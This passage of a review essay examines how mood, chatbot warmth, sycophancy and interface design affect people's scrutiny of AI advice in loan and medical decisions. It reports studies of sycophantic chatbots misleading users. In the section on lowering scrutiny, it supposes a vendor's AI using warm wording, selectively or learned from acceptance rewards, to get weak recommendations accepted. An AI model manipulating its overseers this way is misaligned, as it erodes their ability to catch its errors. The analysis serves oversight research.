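In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested whether a chatbot's warmth makes people accept more wrong answers. They asked 199 people six factual questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each. Half of the answers were wrong. For some participants, a warm chatbot had rewritten the neutral answers, adding emojis, emotional words, an opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly closing line. Everyone could search the web, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

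People were more likely to agree with wrong answers from the warm chatbot than from the neutral one (p = .030). Someone who would accept 50% of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers would accept an estimated 67% or so of the warm one's (uncertainty range 52% to 80%). Warmth increased agreement with right answers by almost as much, though that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .057). Yazan and colleagues present the result for wrong answers as evidence that warmth increases overreliance, but warmth seems to have made people more likely to agree in general, without making them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

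Warmth also had no detectable effect on whether people opened other sources to check an answer. This is the closest measure of scrutiny in any of these experiments, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction. The statistical model for agreement adjusted for people's trust in chatbots, which they reported after the task. If the warm chatbot had raised that trust, the adjustment would have hidden part of warmth's effect on agreement.

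*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found no such advantage for warmth. Neither a warm style nor references to the user's personal situation detectably changed people's decisions, and the plain, neutral assistant was the most persuasive. The study suggests that people who want to be accurate may prefer a source that seems cold but competent. Its participants judged a budget with no correct answer, so the finding doesn't directly contradict Yazan and colleagues' result on wrong answers.

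Studies of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter users and agree with them, often find larger effects. For example, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) looked at personal conflicts in which most outside observers thought the user was in the wrong. People who got sycophantic replies rated themselves as more in the right than people who got non-sycophantic replies. But the replies also differed in content. The sycophantic ones told users they had behaved well, and people may simply have believed this.

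*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) separated agreement from tone by comparing two chatbots with similar sentiment. One endorsed users' misconceptions about how to fix a faulty machine-learning program, and the other corrected them. The 24 participants relied more on unhelpful advice from the agreeable chatbot and did worse with it, yet 71% said they noticed no difference between the chatbots. A chatbot can therefore mislead users by agreeing with them, even when its tone is no warmer.

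The largest of these experiments is more reassuring. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 decision tasks, such as dividing an investment or forecasting the stock market. An ordinary chatbot flattered them and offered 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. Even so, talking to it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together and improved accuracy on tasks with a correct answer. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this convergence but didn't push people further apart than having no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and correct for it. They also found no evidence that flattery makes criticism easier to accept.

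Making a real system warmer may also make it less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared models before and after such training. The warm models' error rates were 6.8 percentage points higher on ordinary questions, 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed emotions. If mood affects what users type, it could therefore affect the quality of the advice they get as well as how they read it. The study did not measure whether users accepted the models' errors.

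### Lowering scrutiny without a false statement

Suppose the company that supplies the bank's AI earns more when officers accept more recommendations. The company keeps the three true reasons for refusing the bakery, but adds a friendly greeting and thanks Ines for her patience with a long queue. An auditor who checked every factual statement would find no errors. But if the wording makes Ines feel that all is well, she may be less likely to open the accounts. The system could also learn to write this way if its training rewarded accepted recommendations.

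This would only work if several things were true, and the evidence for them is uneven:

1. **The company can change the tone while leaving the facts alone.** Language models make this easy, though the joke about knitting shows how a rewrite can also change the content.
2. **The tone changes how users feel.** Jin and colleagues found a small effect of this kind with soothing explanations.
3. **The feeling makes users check less.** Nobody in these studies tested this link directly. Yazan and colleagues recorded checking but not participants' feelings, and their result on checking was inconclusive.
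4. **Users accept more wrong advice as a result.** Yazan and colleagues found more acceptance of wrong answers, but no evidence that less checking caused it.
5. **Users don't notice the tone and correct for it.** Affect-as-information theory predicts that people will discount a feeling once they trace it to the wording. In Okoso and colleagues' experiments, 61 people raised concerns about manipulation or bias when asked about AI adjusting its tone, but the researchers didn't test whether such suspicion protects anyone.

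The harm would also depend on when the company used the warm tone. Suppose officers follow 80% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice when the wording is neutral, so discrimination is 30 points. If warmth had the effects that Yazan and colleagues estimated, using it everywhere would raise those rates to about 89% and 67%, and discrimination would fall to 22 points. If the company used it only when the AI's case was weak, and those were the cases where the AI was wrong, officers would still follow 80% of right advice but 67% of wrong advice, and discrimination would fall to 13 points. None of these experiments tested selective warmth, but a system that can estimate its own confidence could apply it automatically.

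A company might struggle to find a tone that works. Humour backfired in Okoso and colleagues' experiment, and extremely persuasive rationales increased agreement less than neutral ones did in Marusich and colleagues' experiment. But a company with many users could try different wordings and keep whichever got the most recommendations accepted, without knowing why it worked.

This could also happen without anyone intending it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it had made the model excessively sycophantic. According to Bo and colleagues, the company blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, show why such ratings can be a poor guide. In two experiments with about 200 participants each, people who used a chatbot instructed to put accuracy before agreement found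 it less respectful, less satisfying and less trustworthy than the same model without those instructions. Yet in separate tests, the chatbot with the instructions kept to the truth under pressure 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version.

The same experiments suggest a limit to this pressure. Users rated the ordinary chatbot at least as highly as versions instructed to flatter them more, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found extra sycophancy less useful and less enjoyable. Users seem to like roughly the amount of flattery they already get. A company would therefore have little reason to add more to satisfy users, but it might still have a reason to change the tone to get its recommendations accepted.

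## Surveys and daily-life evidence on moods and lasting differences between users

Ines and Robert have good and bad days, but they also differ in lasting ways, such as temperament, experience and attitude to AI. If moods matter more than these lasting differences, the same officer might catch an error at ten in the morning and miss it at three in the afternoon.

### Usual mood and the need for explanations

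In *Do Users' Explainability Needs in Software Change with Mood?*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2025) looked for a link between mood and how much explanation people want from everyday software. They reanalysed a survey in which people had described what they wanted their software to explain. The 66 people who had also completed a mood questionnaire listed 240 things they wanted explained, about half of which concerned how to do something with the program.

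People's general mood was almost uncorrelated with how many needs they listed (r = −0.02) and did not correlate significantly with any of the five kinds of need. But with only 66 people, the true correlation between mood and the number of needs could be anywhere from about −0.26 to 0.22.

People whose moods swing more wanted more explanation of the user interface (r = 0.33, p = .007). But only 10 of the 240 needs concerned the interface, so the correlation depends on at most ten people who expressed such a need. Obaidi and colleagues ran 28 tests, and one or two would be significant by chance alone. Two were significant, and the other showed that younger people wanted more interface explanations.

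They report that they couldn't reject any of their main null hypotheses after correcting for multiple tests. But the correction they describe would set a threshold of .0083 for the six tests on mood swings, and a p-value of .007 would pass, so they may have applied a stricter correction. Either way, ten mentions are too few to support a conclusion.

The questionnaire also can't show whether these needs change with mood. It contains statements such as "I usually feel quite cheerful", so it measures a person's usual mood. Even the score for mood swings measures a lasting trait, so Robert could score high on it while feeling calm. Obaidi and colleagues suggest that passing emotions may affect what people want explained, but they didn't record participants' moods at the moments when participants wanted an explanation. Wanting an explanation also doesn't show that someone will read it carefully.

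### Need for cognition and decision habits

Need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy careful thinking, ought to be one of the most important traits here. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, tested it with a task much like Ines and Robert's. Each of 288 people accepted or rejected eight loan applications, and most of these people had help from an AI that was right on five of the eight. Four groups also saw an explanation: similar applicants, each factor's contribution, an if-then rule, or changes to the application that would have reversed the AI's prediction.

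People high in need for cognition were no more accurate than people low in it (p = .78) and found the decisions about as difficult (p = .47). The accuracy estimate is precise enough to rule out an advantage of more than about 5 percentage points for the high group, or about 4 for the low group. Both groups ranked the explanation second in importance, behind the details of the loan, although Cau and Spano had expected people low in need for cognition to treat it as a last resort.

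The AI's stated confidence had a much clearer effect. High confidence multiplied people's odds of agreeing with the AI by about 3.4, which would raise a 50% agreement rate to 77%.

Need for cognition could still affect reliance, since Cau and Spano's planned tests of the trait covered accuracy but not how often each group followed right and wrong advice. The earlier findings they review are mixed. In one study of music recommendations, explanations made people low in need for cognition more confident and people high in it less confident, but a follow-up found that the trait had no effect on how people perceived explanations. An experiment on interfaces that force people to think before accepting advice did find differences between people high and low in the trait.

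Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Buck to AI*, measured how long people spent on explanations, which is closer to scrutiny. They had 810 volunteers judge whether ten statements about food were facts or myths. The volunteers could ask for ChatGPT's verdict, which was wrong on four of the ten, and then for its explanation. A questionnaire measured how the volunteers usually make decisions, including vigilance (gathering information thoroughly) and buckpassing (leaving decisions to others).

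People spent an average of 14.3 seconds on the explanations. Those one standard deviation more vigilant than average took about 1.2 seconds longer, and those one standard deviation higher in buckpassing took about 1.2 seconds less. Vigilance and buckpassing, together with age, education, knowledge of nutrition and opinion of AI, explained only about 2% of the variation in reading time. Buckpassers also asked for the AI's verdict more often, but they weren't significantly less accurate.

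Mei and colleagues also measured hypervigilance, a rushed and anxious way of making decisions. Hypervigilance didn't significantly affect reading time or how much people said they relied on the AI, but it correlates so strongly with buckpassing (r = 0.59) that their effects are hard to separate.

Some people never looked at the AI's verdict, and others looked every time. Their scores on a questionnaire about decision habits explained less than 1% of this variation, whereas differences between participants and between statements together explained 47%. People therefore seem to have differed in important ways that the questionnaire didn't measure.

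We can't assume those differences last. The study took about nine minutes, so each person's mood probably stayed much the same throughout, and the statistical model would have counted its effect as a difference between people. The same is true of any single-session experiment. If Ines takes part on a good day and Robert on a bad one, they will look like two different kinds of person, even if their results would have been reversed a week later.

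### Attitudes to AI and professional experience

In Shirase's X-ray experiment, people's propensity to trust predicted their initial trust in the aid, but emotion had no significant effect. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) studied how attitudes affected performance by having 295 people judge whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. Each face came with a prediction, supposedly from either humans or an AI, that was right half the time.

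People agreed with the prediction on 76% of faces when it was right and 43% when it was wrong. Most of this gap would exist without any guidance, although Pearson and colleagues see it as strategic use of the guidance. In an earlier study, people classified 67% of faces correctly by themselves. Equally accurate people who ignored the predictions would agree with about 67% of the right ones and 33% of the wrong ones. The predictions therefore seem to have raised agreement by about ten points whether they were right or wrong, and accuracy stayed about the same, at 66%.

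Among people who thought the predictions came from an AI, those with less negative attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from fake ones. Sensitivity (d′) was 0.19 lower for each point less negative on a five-point attitude scale. For an average participant with no bias towards either answer, a one-point difference would mean accuracy of about 63% instead of 67%.

The link was not significant among people who thought the predictions came from humans, and Pearson and colleagues suggest that AI may be "uniquely placed" to bias people. But they analysed the two groups separately and report no test of the difference between them. The figure for all participants was −0.15, so the group with human guidance probably showed a weaker tendency in the same direction. Participants reported their attitudes after the task, so the task could have influenced those attitudes.

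Experience seems to matter far more than any of these attitudes or habits. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms rated correctly from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

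These percentages are rough, because the study split only 27 people into three groups. Still, the most and least experienced radiologists differed by about 26 percentage points when the suggestions were wrong. Among the experiments on mood and AI, only small studies with uncertain results found differences close to that size.

### How much people's moods vary

Studies of daily life show how much moods themselves vary. In experience sampling, people's phones prompt them several times a day to report how they feel. Researchers then divide the variation in these reports into differences between people's usual levels and the ups and downs of each person:

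$$\text{share between people} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

If Ines always rated her mood at 60 out of 100 and Robert always rated his at 45, the share would be 100%. If both averaged 50 but had good and bad hours, it would be 0%.

*A coordinated analysis of variance in affect in daily life* (Scott, Sliwinski and colleagues) analysed seven studies with 2,103 participants. *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026) prompted 209 adults in Australia nine times a day for a week. *Predictors of affect across social contexts* (Tovmasyan, Gamagedara and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 diary datasets. *The variability of emotions, physical complaints, intention, and self-efficacy* covers older adults. The table shows how the variation divides in each paper. A range means that the figure differed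 between studies or feelings.

| Source | Feelings | Between people | Within a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott and colleagues | Pleasant | 26–75% | 25–74% |
| Scott and colleagues | Unpleasant | 34–55% | 45–66% |
| Moeck and colleagues | Pleasant, at that moment | 52% | 48% |
| Moeck and colleagues | Unpleasant, at that moment | 59% | 41% |
| Tovmasyan and colleagues | Various, including loneliness, over a day | 51–65% | 35–49% |
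| Tovmasyan and colleagues | Various, including loneliness, at that moment | 35–97% | 3–65% |
| *The variability of emotions, physical complaints, intention, and self-efficacy* | Various, in older adults | 29–53% | 47–71% |

A person's own moods generally vary about as much as people differ. On Moeck and colleagues' 100-point scale for pleasant feelings, two random moments in one person's week would differ by about 15 points on average, and two random people's usual levels would differ by about 17. Fifteen points is roughly three quarters of a standard deviation, whereas the average mood induction changes reported feelings by 1.32 standard deviations. Experiments therefore tend to create bigger mood differences than an officer would usually experience between cases.

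These shares are approximate. Some of the variation within a person is just imprecision in the ratings. Correcting for this with the reliability figures that Moeck and colleagues report would raise the share of variation between people to about 58% for pleasant feelings and 67% for unpleasant ones. But a week-long study can't distinguish a gloomy person from a cheerful person having a bad week, so it exaggerates lasting differences.

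Most of the variation in a person's emotions happens within a day rather than between days. Among the older adults, changes within a day accounted for 41% to 56% of all the variation in emotions, and differences between days for only 6% to 19%. Even if mood strongly affected reliance, the bank would gain little by identifying its officers' bad days, since a typical day contains both good and bad hours. The officers also couldn't give much warning of their bad days. When Moeck and colleagues' participants expected to feel 10 points more pleasant than usual the next day, they felt only about 2.6 points more pleasant.

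None of these studies involved AI advice, so we can't use them to estimate how much reliance varies with mood. If a gloomy hour and a gloomy temperament affected scrutiny equally, about half of mood's influence would be a lasting difference between officers, which training might address. But their effects may differ. In *Influence of anxiety and the degree of benevolence on advice-taking*, for example, people took more advice after an anxiety-inducing film clip, but people with lasting anxiety took about as much as calm people.

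### Changes over three days

Researchers have rarely followed the same people as they use AI explanations over several days. Bernardo and Seva did so with 103 people for three days, and by the third day, people's stated trust had become a poorer guide to whether they would rely on the AI.

The feelings in that study were reactions to the explanations, not moods that people brought with them. The reported analysis also compares different people at each stage, so it can't show whether the same person trusts the AI more on days when they feel better. But the study shows that behaviour can change for reasons unrelated to mood. If participants read explanations less closely as the system became familiar, researchers running a diary study could mistake growing boredom for an effect of bad moods, unless they accounted for how long each person had used the system.

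### Evidence from professionals at work

A limited search, which didn't cover content moderators, found no field study that links professionals' mood, stress or fatigue to how carefully they read AI explanations. Two recent reviews suggest this gap is part of a wider one. In *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, Raees, Khan and colleagues argue that research on reliance largely overlooks realistic decisions. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) say that research on overreliance in modern workplaces that use AI is still limited.

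Radiology would be a natural field to study, because radiologists make many similar decisions and often work under pressure. *Radiologist burnout* describes how their workload has grown and discusses AI as a possible remedy, but it does not settle whether already exhausted radiologists check the AI less.

Some existing experiments could have tested this with little extra work. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists assess the same 20 brain scans with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. The researchers recorded diagnoses, recommendations and reading times, and could have added a short mood rating before each session, although nine people are too few to detect anything but a huge effect.

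*One Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how people choose between AI models, is the closest field record of feelings during ordinary AI use. For four days, participants logged their emotional state each time they used a model, along with their prompt, their reason for choosing that model and how satisfied they were. The researchers then interviewed ten people. Participants didn't log whether the AI was right or whether they checked its answer, so the diaries can't show whether their feelings were related to how closely they scrutinized it.

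### Why usage logs aren't enough

Companies already hold far larger records than these, but usage logs alone couldn't supply the missing evidence. The bank's system might record when Ines opened an explanation, how long it stayed on her screen and whether she accepted the advice, but not how she felt. The bank could roughly infer her mood from the time of day or the length of her shift, but these also affect her workload and perhaps which cases reach her.

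A log also doesn't show what she was doing while the explanation was open. She may have been checking it against the accounts or thinking about something else. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support cut the average time to read a mammogram from 21 seconds to 13. We can't tell from the times alone whether the radiologists had become careless. The share of cancers they caught fell by 7%, but the share of healthy women they correctly cleared rose by 28%. This could mean that they had started to demand more evidence before flagging a scan, and not just that they looked less carefully. In an earlier study that the paper cites, reading took longer with AI, at 72 seconds instead of 63.

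Acceptance rates are just as ambiguous, since an officer may agree with advice that had no influence on her. Campagner et al. (2026) therefore developed measures of an AI's influence. They applied these measures to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and about 15,000 decisions, and found differences in influence that agreement rates had not shown.

Adding mood ratings to the log would help, but it wouldn't show what causes what. A difficult application or an AI that keeps making mistakes might irritate Ines and also make her reject the AI's advice.

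A convincing field study would ask officers how they feel before they see a case, assign cases at random, include some explanations with known errors, and record whether officers open the evidence that exposes those errors. It could then compare each officer's performance in good and bad moods. If officers catch half of the planted errors, and a mood one standard deviation worse than their own average changes that rate by 5 percentage points, the study would need about 780 planted errors for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With 20 officers each seeing one planted error per working day, the study would take about two months. Detecting a 2-point effect would require about 4,900 errors, or roughly a year.

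Keeping people in such a study for a year would be difficult. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) tested an AI companion and combined several mood ratings a day with the system's own estimates of how people felt. The study lasted only 14 days, and 5 of the 24 people who signed up withdrew.

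## Tests of ways to keep users scrutinising

The bank can't control its officers' moods, but it can change how they work with the AI. Some measures try to make officers check the advice whatever their mood, while others target the feelings themselves. Either kind can make officers warier without making them better at spotting mistakes, so that they follow wrong advice less often only because they follow all advice less often.

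### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts a quick decision so that people think about it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied cognitive forcing to AI advice. They showed 199 people photos of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. In two ordinary versions, people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In the three forcing versions, they had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or choose their own answer first.

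When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, people agreed with it 64% of the time in the ordinary versions and 48% in the forcing versions. Yet accuracy over all the meals was almost the same, at 56% and 57%. These figures imply that people followed right advice slightly less often with forcing, about 67% of the time instead of 72%. Discrimination between right and wrong advice therefore rose from about 8 points to 19, so forcing seems to have done more than make people wary. But on the meals where the AI was wrong, people in the forcing versions still did much worse than people working without it. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 49% without the AI and 8% in the ordinary versions.

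The three forcing versions didn't differ significantly from each other, so we can't tell whether waiting, clicking or answering first helped most.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing mainly benefited people high in need for cognition. This holds for the complete answer, which included choosing the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of correct complete answers from 2% to 11% among people high in the trait, and from 3% to 6% among people low in it. But the gains in spotting the ingredient to remove were similar, at 21 and 17 points. Forcing may have prompted both groups to notice the AI's mistake, while only people high in need for cognition went on to solve the rest of the problem.

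Later results are less encouraging. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing interventions failed to reduce how much AI recommendations influenced 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among those low in need for cognition. It also describes an experiment that gave people only part of the AI's solution, to make them work out the rest. This reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with giving no explanation, but showing the whole solution reduced it more, perhaps because a complete solution is easier to check.

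People may also refuse to tolerate forcing. Participants in the 2021 experiment found the forcing versions more complex, though they didn't rate the task as harder. They also trusted and liked these versions slightly less, but those differences could have been due to chance. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a commentator, Riva, who expects consumers to abandon systems that impose such friction but professionals in high-stakes work to tolerate it. A bank, for example, can require its officers to open the accounts before they accept a refusal.

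If a good mood makes people skim by default, forcing should help happy users most, much as an instruction to judge the arguments made happy students respond to argument quality. But answering first could preserve a mood's influence. In a good mood, Ines might judge the bakery too favourably, then stick to that judgement when the AI disagrees. An experiment could test both possibilities by inducing moods, assigning people to ordinary or forcing versions, and including both right and wrong advice. Buçinca and colleagues didn't report measuring mood, so we can't tell from their results whether forcing narrows the gap between happy and sad users.

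### Changing when people see the advice

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested the timing of advice in three preregistered experiments. People judged whether two photos showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right on 92.5% of the pairs. The researchers concluded that delaying advice can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

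In one experiment, 80 people could ask for the AI's verdict and did so on about 27% of pairs. When the AI was right, they did slightly worse than with automatic advice. They did somewhat better when it was wrong, though that second difference wasn't significant. Overall accuracy didn't change. People tended to follow the advice they asked for, probably because they asked when they were unsure.

In another experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict but had to ask for a score showing how similar it found the faces. They asked for the score on 20% of the pairs the AI got wrong and 12% of those it got right, which suggests they had some sense of when to be suspicious. But asking didn't help them much. People who requested the score followed the AI less often, even when it was right. The score was only a number, so it gave them no rationale to check.

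The last experiment doesn't fit the paper's summary. In one condition, 86 people answered first and saw the AI's verdict only if it disagreed with them. They switched in 59% of disagreements when the AI was right and 16% when it was wrong, which looks like good judgement. Kokje and colleagues say people followed the AI less in this condition than when they saw its verdict immediately. But that comparison includes only cases where the verdict appeared, and in this condition it appeared only when the person had already reached the opposite conclusion.

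The table compares final answers across all cases instead, using rates calculated from the figures in both papers. For the meals, it covers only the choice of which ingredient to remove. The last column gives sensitivity (d′).

| Experiment and condition | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Discrimination | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meals: advice shown immediately | 72% | 64% | 8 points | 0.2 |
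| Meals: forcing versions | 67% | 48% | 19 points | 0.5 |
| Faces: first answers without advice | 89% | 26% | 64 points | 1.9 |
| Faces: advice shown immediately | 94% | 28% | 66 points | 2.1 |
| Faces: advice shown only after disagreement | 96% | 38% | 58 points | 2.0 |

Showing advice only after a disagreement made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and hardly changed their sensitivity. Part of the problem is that a person who independently makes the same mistake as the AI gets no warning. Accuracy still rose from about 88% on first answers to 93%, because the AI was right 92.5% of the time and agreeing with it usually led to the correct answer.

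The "ask if you want it" design also lets mood affect who sees the advice. Gino and colleagues found that anxious people ask for advice more often, so a button for requesting it could make reliance depend more on mood, unless officers also had to look at the evidence before pressing it.

### Raising the stakes

A bank could also give its officers a stronger reason to be right. In *Raising the Stakes* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, before and after seeing an AI's verdict. The AI was wrong on about half of the reviews. Some participants believed they would receive a fixed payment, while others started with a possible bonus and lost part of it for each mistake. A mistake cost 80 cents from a $2 bonus on "high stakes" reviews and 10 cents from a $1 bonus on "low stakes" reviews.

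People with high stakes were more likely than those on fixed pay to switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one (p = .008), and about as likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong. That would mean they were slightly better at telling right advice from wrong. But the effect size was only 0.023 on a scale from −1 to 1, too small to be significant in a comparison of 85 people. The test probably treated each decision as coming from a different person, which exaggerates the evidence. Accuracy was 48% or 49% whatever the pay, which is about chance level.

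A second experiment, with 76 people, added explanations that highlighted the words behind the AI's verdict. Haduong and Smith conclude that these explanations increased overreliance, but their results provide little evidence that explanations have this effect under pressure. Their main evidence is that, on low-stakes reviews, people paid by performance gave up right answers more often than people on fixed pay. But both groups saw the highlights, and the first experiment found a difference of almost the same size without them (−0.021 and −0.024 on the same scale). When they compared people who saw explanations with people who didn't, the explanations did not significantly predict either kind of reliance.

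Pressure may also change how people feel. Haduong and Smith discuss "choking", in which anxiety makes people perform worse when a lot depends on the result, but they don't report measuring anxiety. An officer who fears losing her bonus may open the accounts, or she may doubt her own judgement and defer to the AI. To find out which, researchers would have to measure both her anxiety and what she checks.

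### Naming the source of a mood

Affect-as-information theory suggests a much simpler remedy. If Ines would discount her good mood once she remembered that it came from the football, the bank could ask her, before she starts a batch of cases, to note anything that has affected her mood. If the weather reminder in Sinclair, Mark and Clore's experiment is a guide, this should help her reject bad advice without making her reject good advice.

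The emotional explanation in the lottery experiments was the closest test of this with AI. It warned people about bias but didn't tell them where their feelings came from, and it accompanied a recommendation. A user could easily take the warning to mean that her own choice was emotional and the AI's was not. That might make her rely on the AI more without helping her judge its advice.

Reminders could also lead users to discount useful feelings. Suppose Robert is irritated because the AI has given him three vague explanations in a row. If a reminder on the screen says to set aside his emotions, he may ignore a reaction that should have made him suspicious. A reminder about events outside work would be safer than a general warning about feelings, although he might still blame a bad night for annoyance that the AI had caused.

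### Asking angry users to stay neutral

In Lammert's 2025 experiment on emotion regulation, some participants first received an instruction to stay neutral and approach what followed objectively and analytically. Everyone then went through an anger induction, made a lottery choice and received a recommendation with a guided explanation, an emotional explanation or no explanation. In her dissertation, Lammert reports that the instruction was associated with more reliance on the AI, and that reliance appeared to be higher still when people also received an explanation.

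This isn't evidence of better calibration, because neither this study nor the team's other lottery experiments included recommendations known to be wrong. The instruction might have helped participants see the value of good advice or made them more compliant. Lammert says explanations should not encourage uncritical acceptance, but also describes the instruction as a way to improve people's acceptance of explanations.

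The instruction also asked people both to control their emotions and to think analytically. Asking them to think analytically could affect reliance even if asking them to control their emotions did nothing. Separating the two effects would require one group told only to stay calm and another told only to check the advice.

Even the effect on decisions is unclear. Richter and colleagues say that what appears to be the same instruction changed people's emotions but did not remove bias from their decisions. This may be compatible with Lammert's account if "decisions" means how much risk people took, not whether they moved towards the recommendation. Still, Lammert suggests using such instructions in disaster control, air traffic control and clinical care, where relying more on wrong advice could be dangerous. An experiment with deliberately wrong recommendations should come before any such use.

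### Systems that sense arousal

Instead of giving everyone the same reminder, a system could try to detect how each user feels. In 2025 Schütze and colleagues proposed a model in which the virtual robot Floka would explain its recommendation one factor at a time while a camera and a smartwatch monitored the user. It would work in three stages:

1. **Arousal.** Software looks for a sudden reaction in the user's face or a change in heart rate. If it finds nothing, Floka goes on to the next factor.
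2. **Understanding.** If it finds a reaction, Floka asks whether something is wrong with the explanation. A language model then helps it repeat the point, rephrase it, contrast it with something else or change the focus.
3. **Agreement.** Floka checks whether the user objects to the factor itself. Someone who thinks their gender shouldn't count, for example, could see what the system would recommend without it.

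The last stage has an advantage over most explanations because it gives the user a way to challenge the recommendation. Schütze and colleagues say the goal is a well-informed decision rather than agreement with the AI. They have not yet tested whether the model achieves this.

The detector seems poorly suited to moods. It compares each reading of facial arousal with the readings from the previous half-second:

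$$z = \frac{\text{current reading} - \text{recent average}}{\text{recent standard deviation}}$$

A value above 2.5 counts as an emotional reaction. This can catch brief surprise, but someone who is steadily gloomy or agitated also has a high or low recent average, so their current reading barely differs from it. The camera would therefore mostly detect feelings caused by the explanation and miss the mood the user was already in. Heart rate might reveal a longer-lasting state, but the model has no defined heart rate threshold for triggering a response.

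It could also produce many false alarms, with Floka asking about blinks. If the camera took 25 readings a second and they varied randomly and independently, about one in 160 would pass the threshold by chance, or one every six or seven seconds. Real readings aren't independent, so the actual rate could be quite different.

Missed errors are a more serious problem, because they matter most for oversight and people don't show surprise at a mistake they haven't noticed. In the team's experiment on fear and happiness, the accidentally wrong explanation drew few reactions in the larger sample. A system that waited for a reaction would often have moved on without asking about it.

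Lammert reports that in the team's early laboratory work, heart rates differed between anxious and happy people, but facial software did not detect the difference. Even a fairly accurate detector would often give false warnings of an uncommon state. If an officer is too agitated to check properly in 20% of cases, and the detector is right 80% of the time whether or not she is agitated, half of its warnings would be false.

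Even with a perfect detector, designers would need a rule for what to do next, and the evidence doesn't provide one. The project's 2024 and 2026 results on arousal only partly agree, and neither experiment showed which users were better at rejecting wrong advice. In 2026, people followed the AI least at moderate arousal, so moving everyone towards that level might make them follow less advice without making them better at rejecting wrong advice.

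Paderborn University's *TRR 318-2* describes a follow-on project, running from January 2026 to June 2029, to build a system for people whose arousal is too high or too low for them to understand an explanation. Both the user and the system are meant to recognise how arousal might affect the decision and be able to intervene. The researchers also plan to study time pressure and eventually apply the findings in medicine. Telling users what the system has detected would at least let them correct its mistakes.

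A company that wanted more of its recommendations accepted could instead use the same sensors to learn which explanation works best on tired or excited users, and save its weakest recommendations for when users are in those states. The bank could detect this by planting wrong recommendations and comparing how often officers accept them when the sensing is on and when it is off.

### European limits on emotion recognition

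Much of this would be illegal at work in the European Union. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can include facial expressions and heart rate. A bank that used a camera to judge whether Ines was too cheerful to review loans would probably break this rule, since preventing bad loans isn't an obvious safety reason. A hospital monitoring a surgeon might have a better case for an exception.

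It is less clear how the ban applies to arousal. The Act doesn't count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions, so a system that detected only tiredness might be allowed. But "arousal" can mean either physical activation or an emotional state, and Schütze and colleagues' model is explicitly meant to detect emotional reactions. Renaming the measurement wouldn't necessarily make the system legal if it still used the measurement to infer how someone felt. The bank could avoid most of this problem by letting officers report their own moods, though they might not answer honestly if their manager could see the results.

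The workplace ban doesn't cover ordinary consumer products, so a shopping or investment app could still try to detect a customer's mood, subject to other rules on privacy and transparency. Article 5 also bans manipulative techniques that seriously distort people's behaviour, but only where they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An app that timed its recommendation of a slightly overpriced product to a customer's mood might stay below that threshold.

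## A calculation of how much mood could affect human oversight

The AI Act limits how far employers may monitor their staff's moods, but it also relies on those staff to catch the AI's mistakes. The threat mood poses to this safeguard depends on how many more mistakes people miss when they are in the wrong mood. Nobody has measured this, but we can calculate what plausible figures would imply.

### What the AI Act requires

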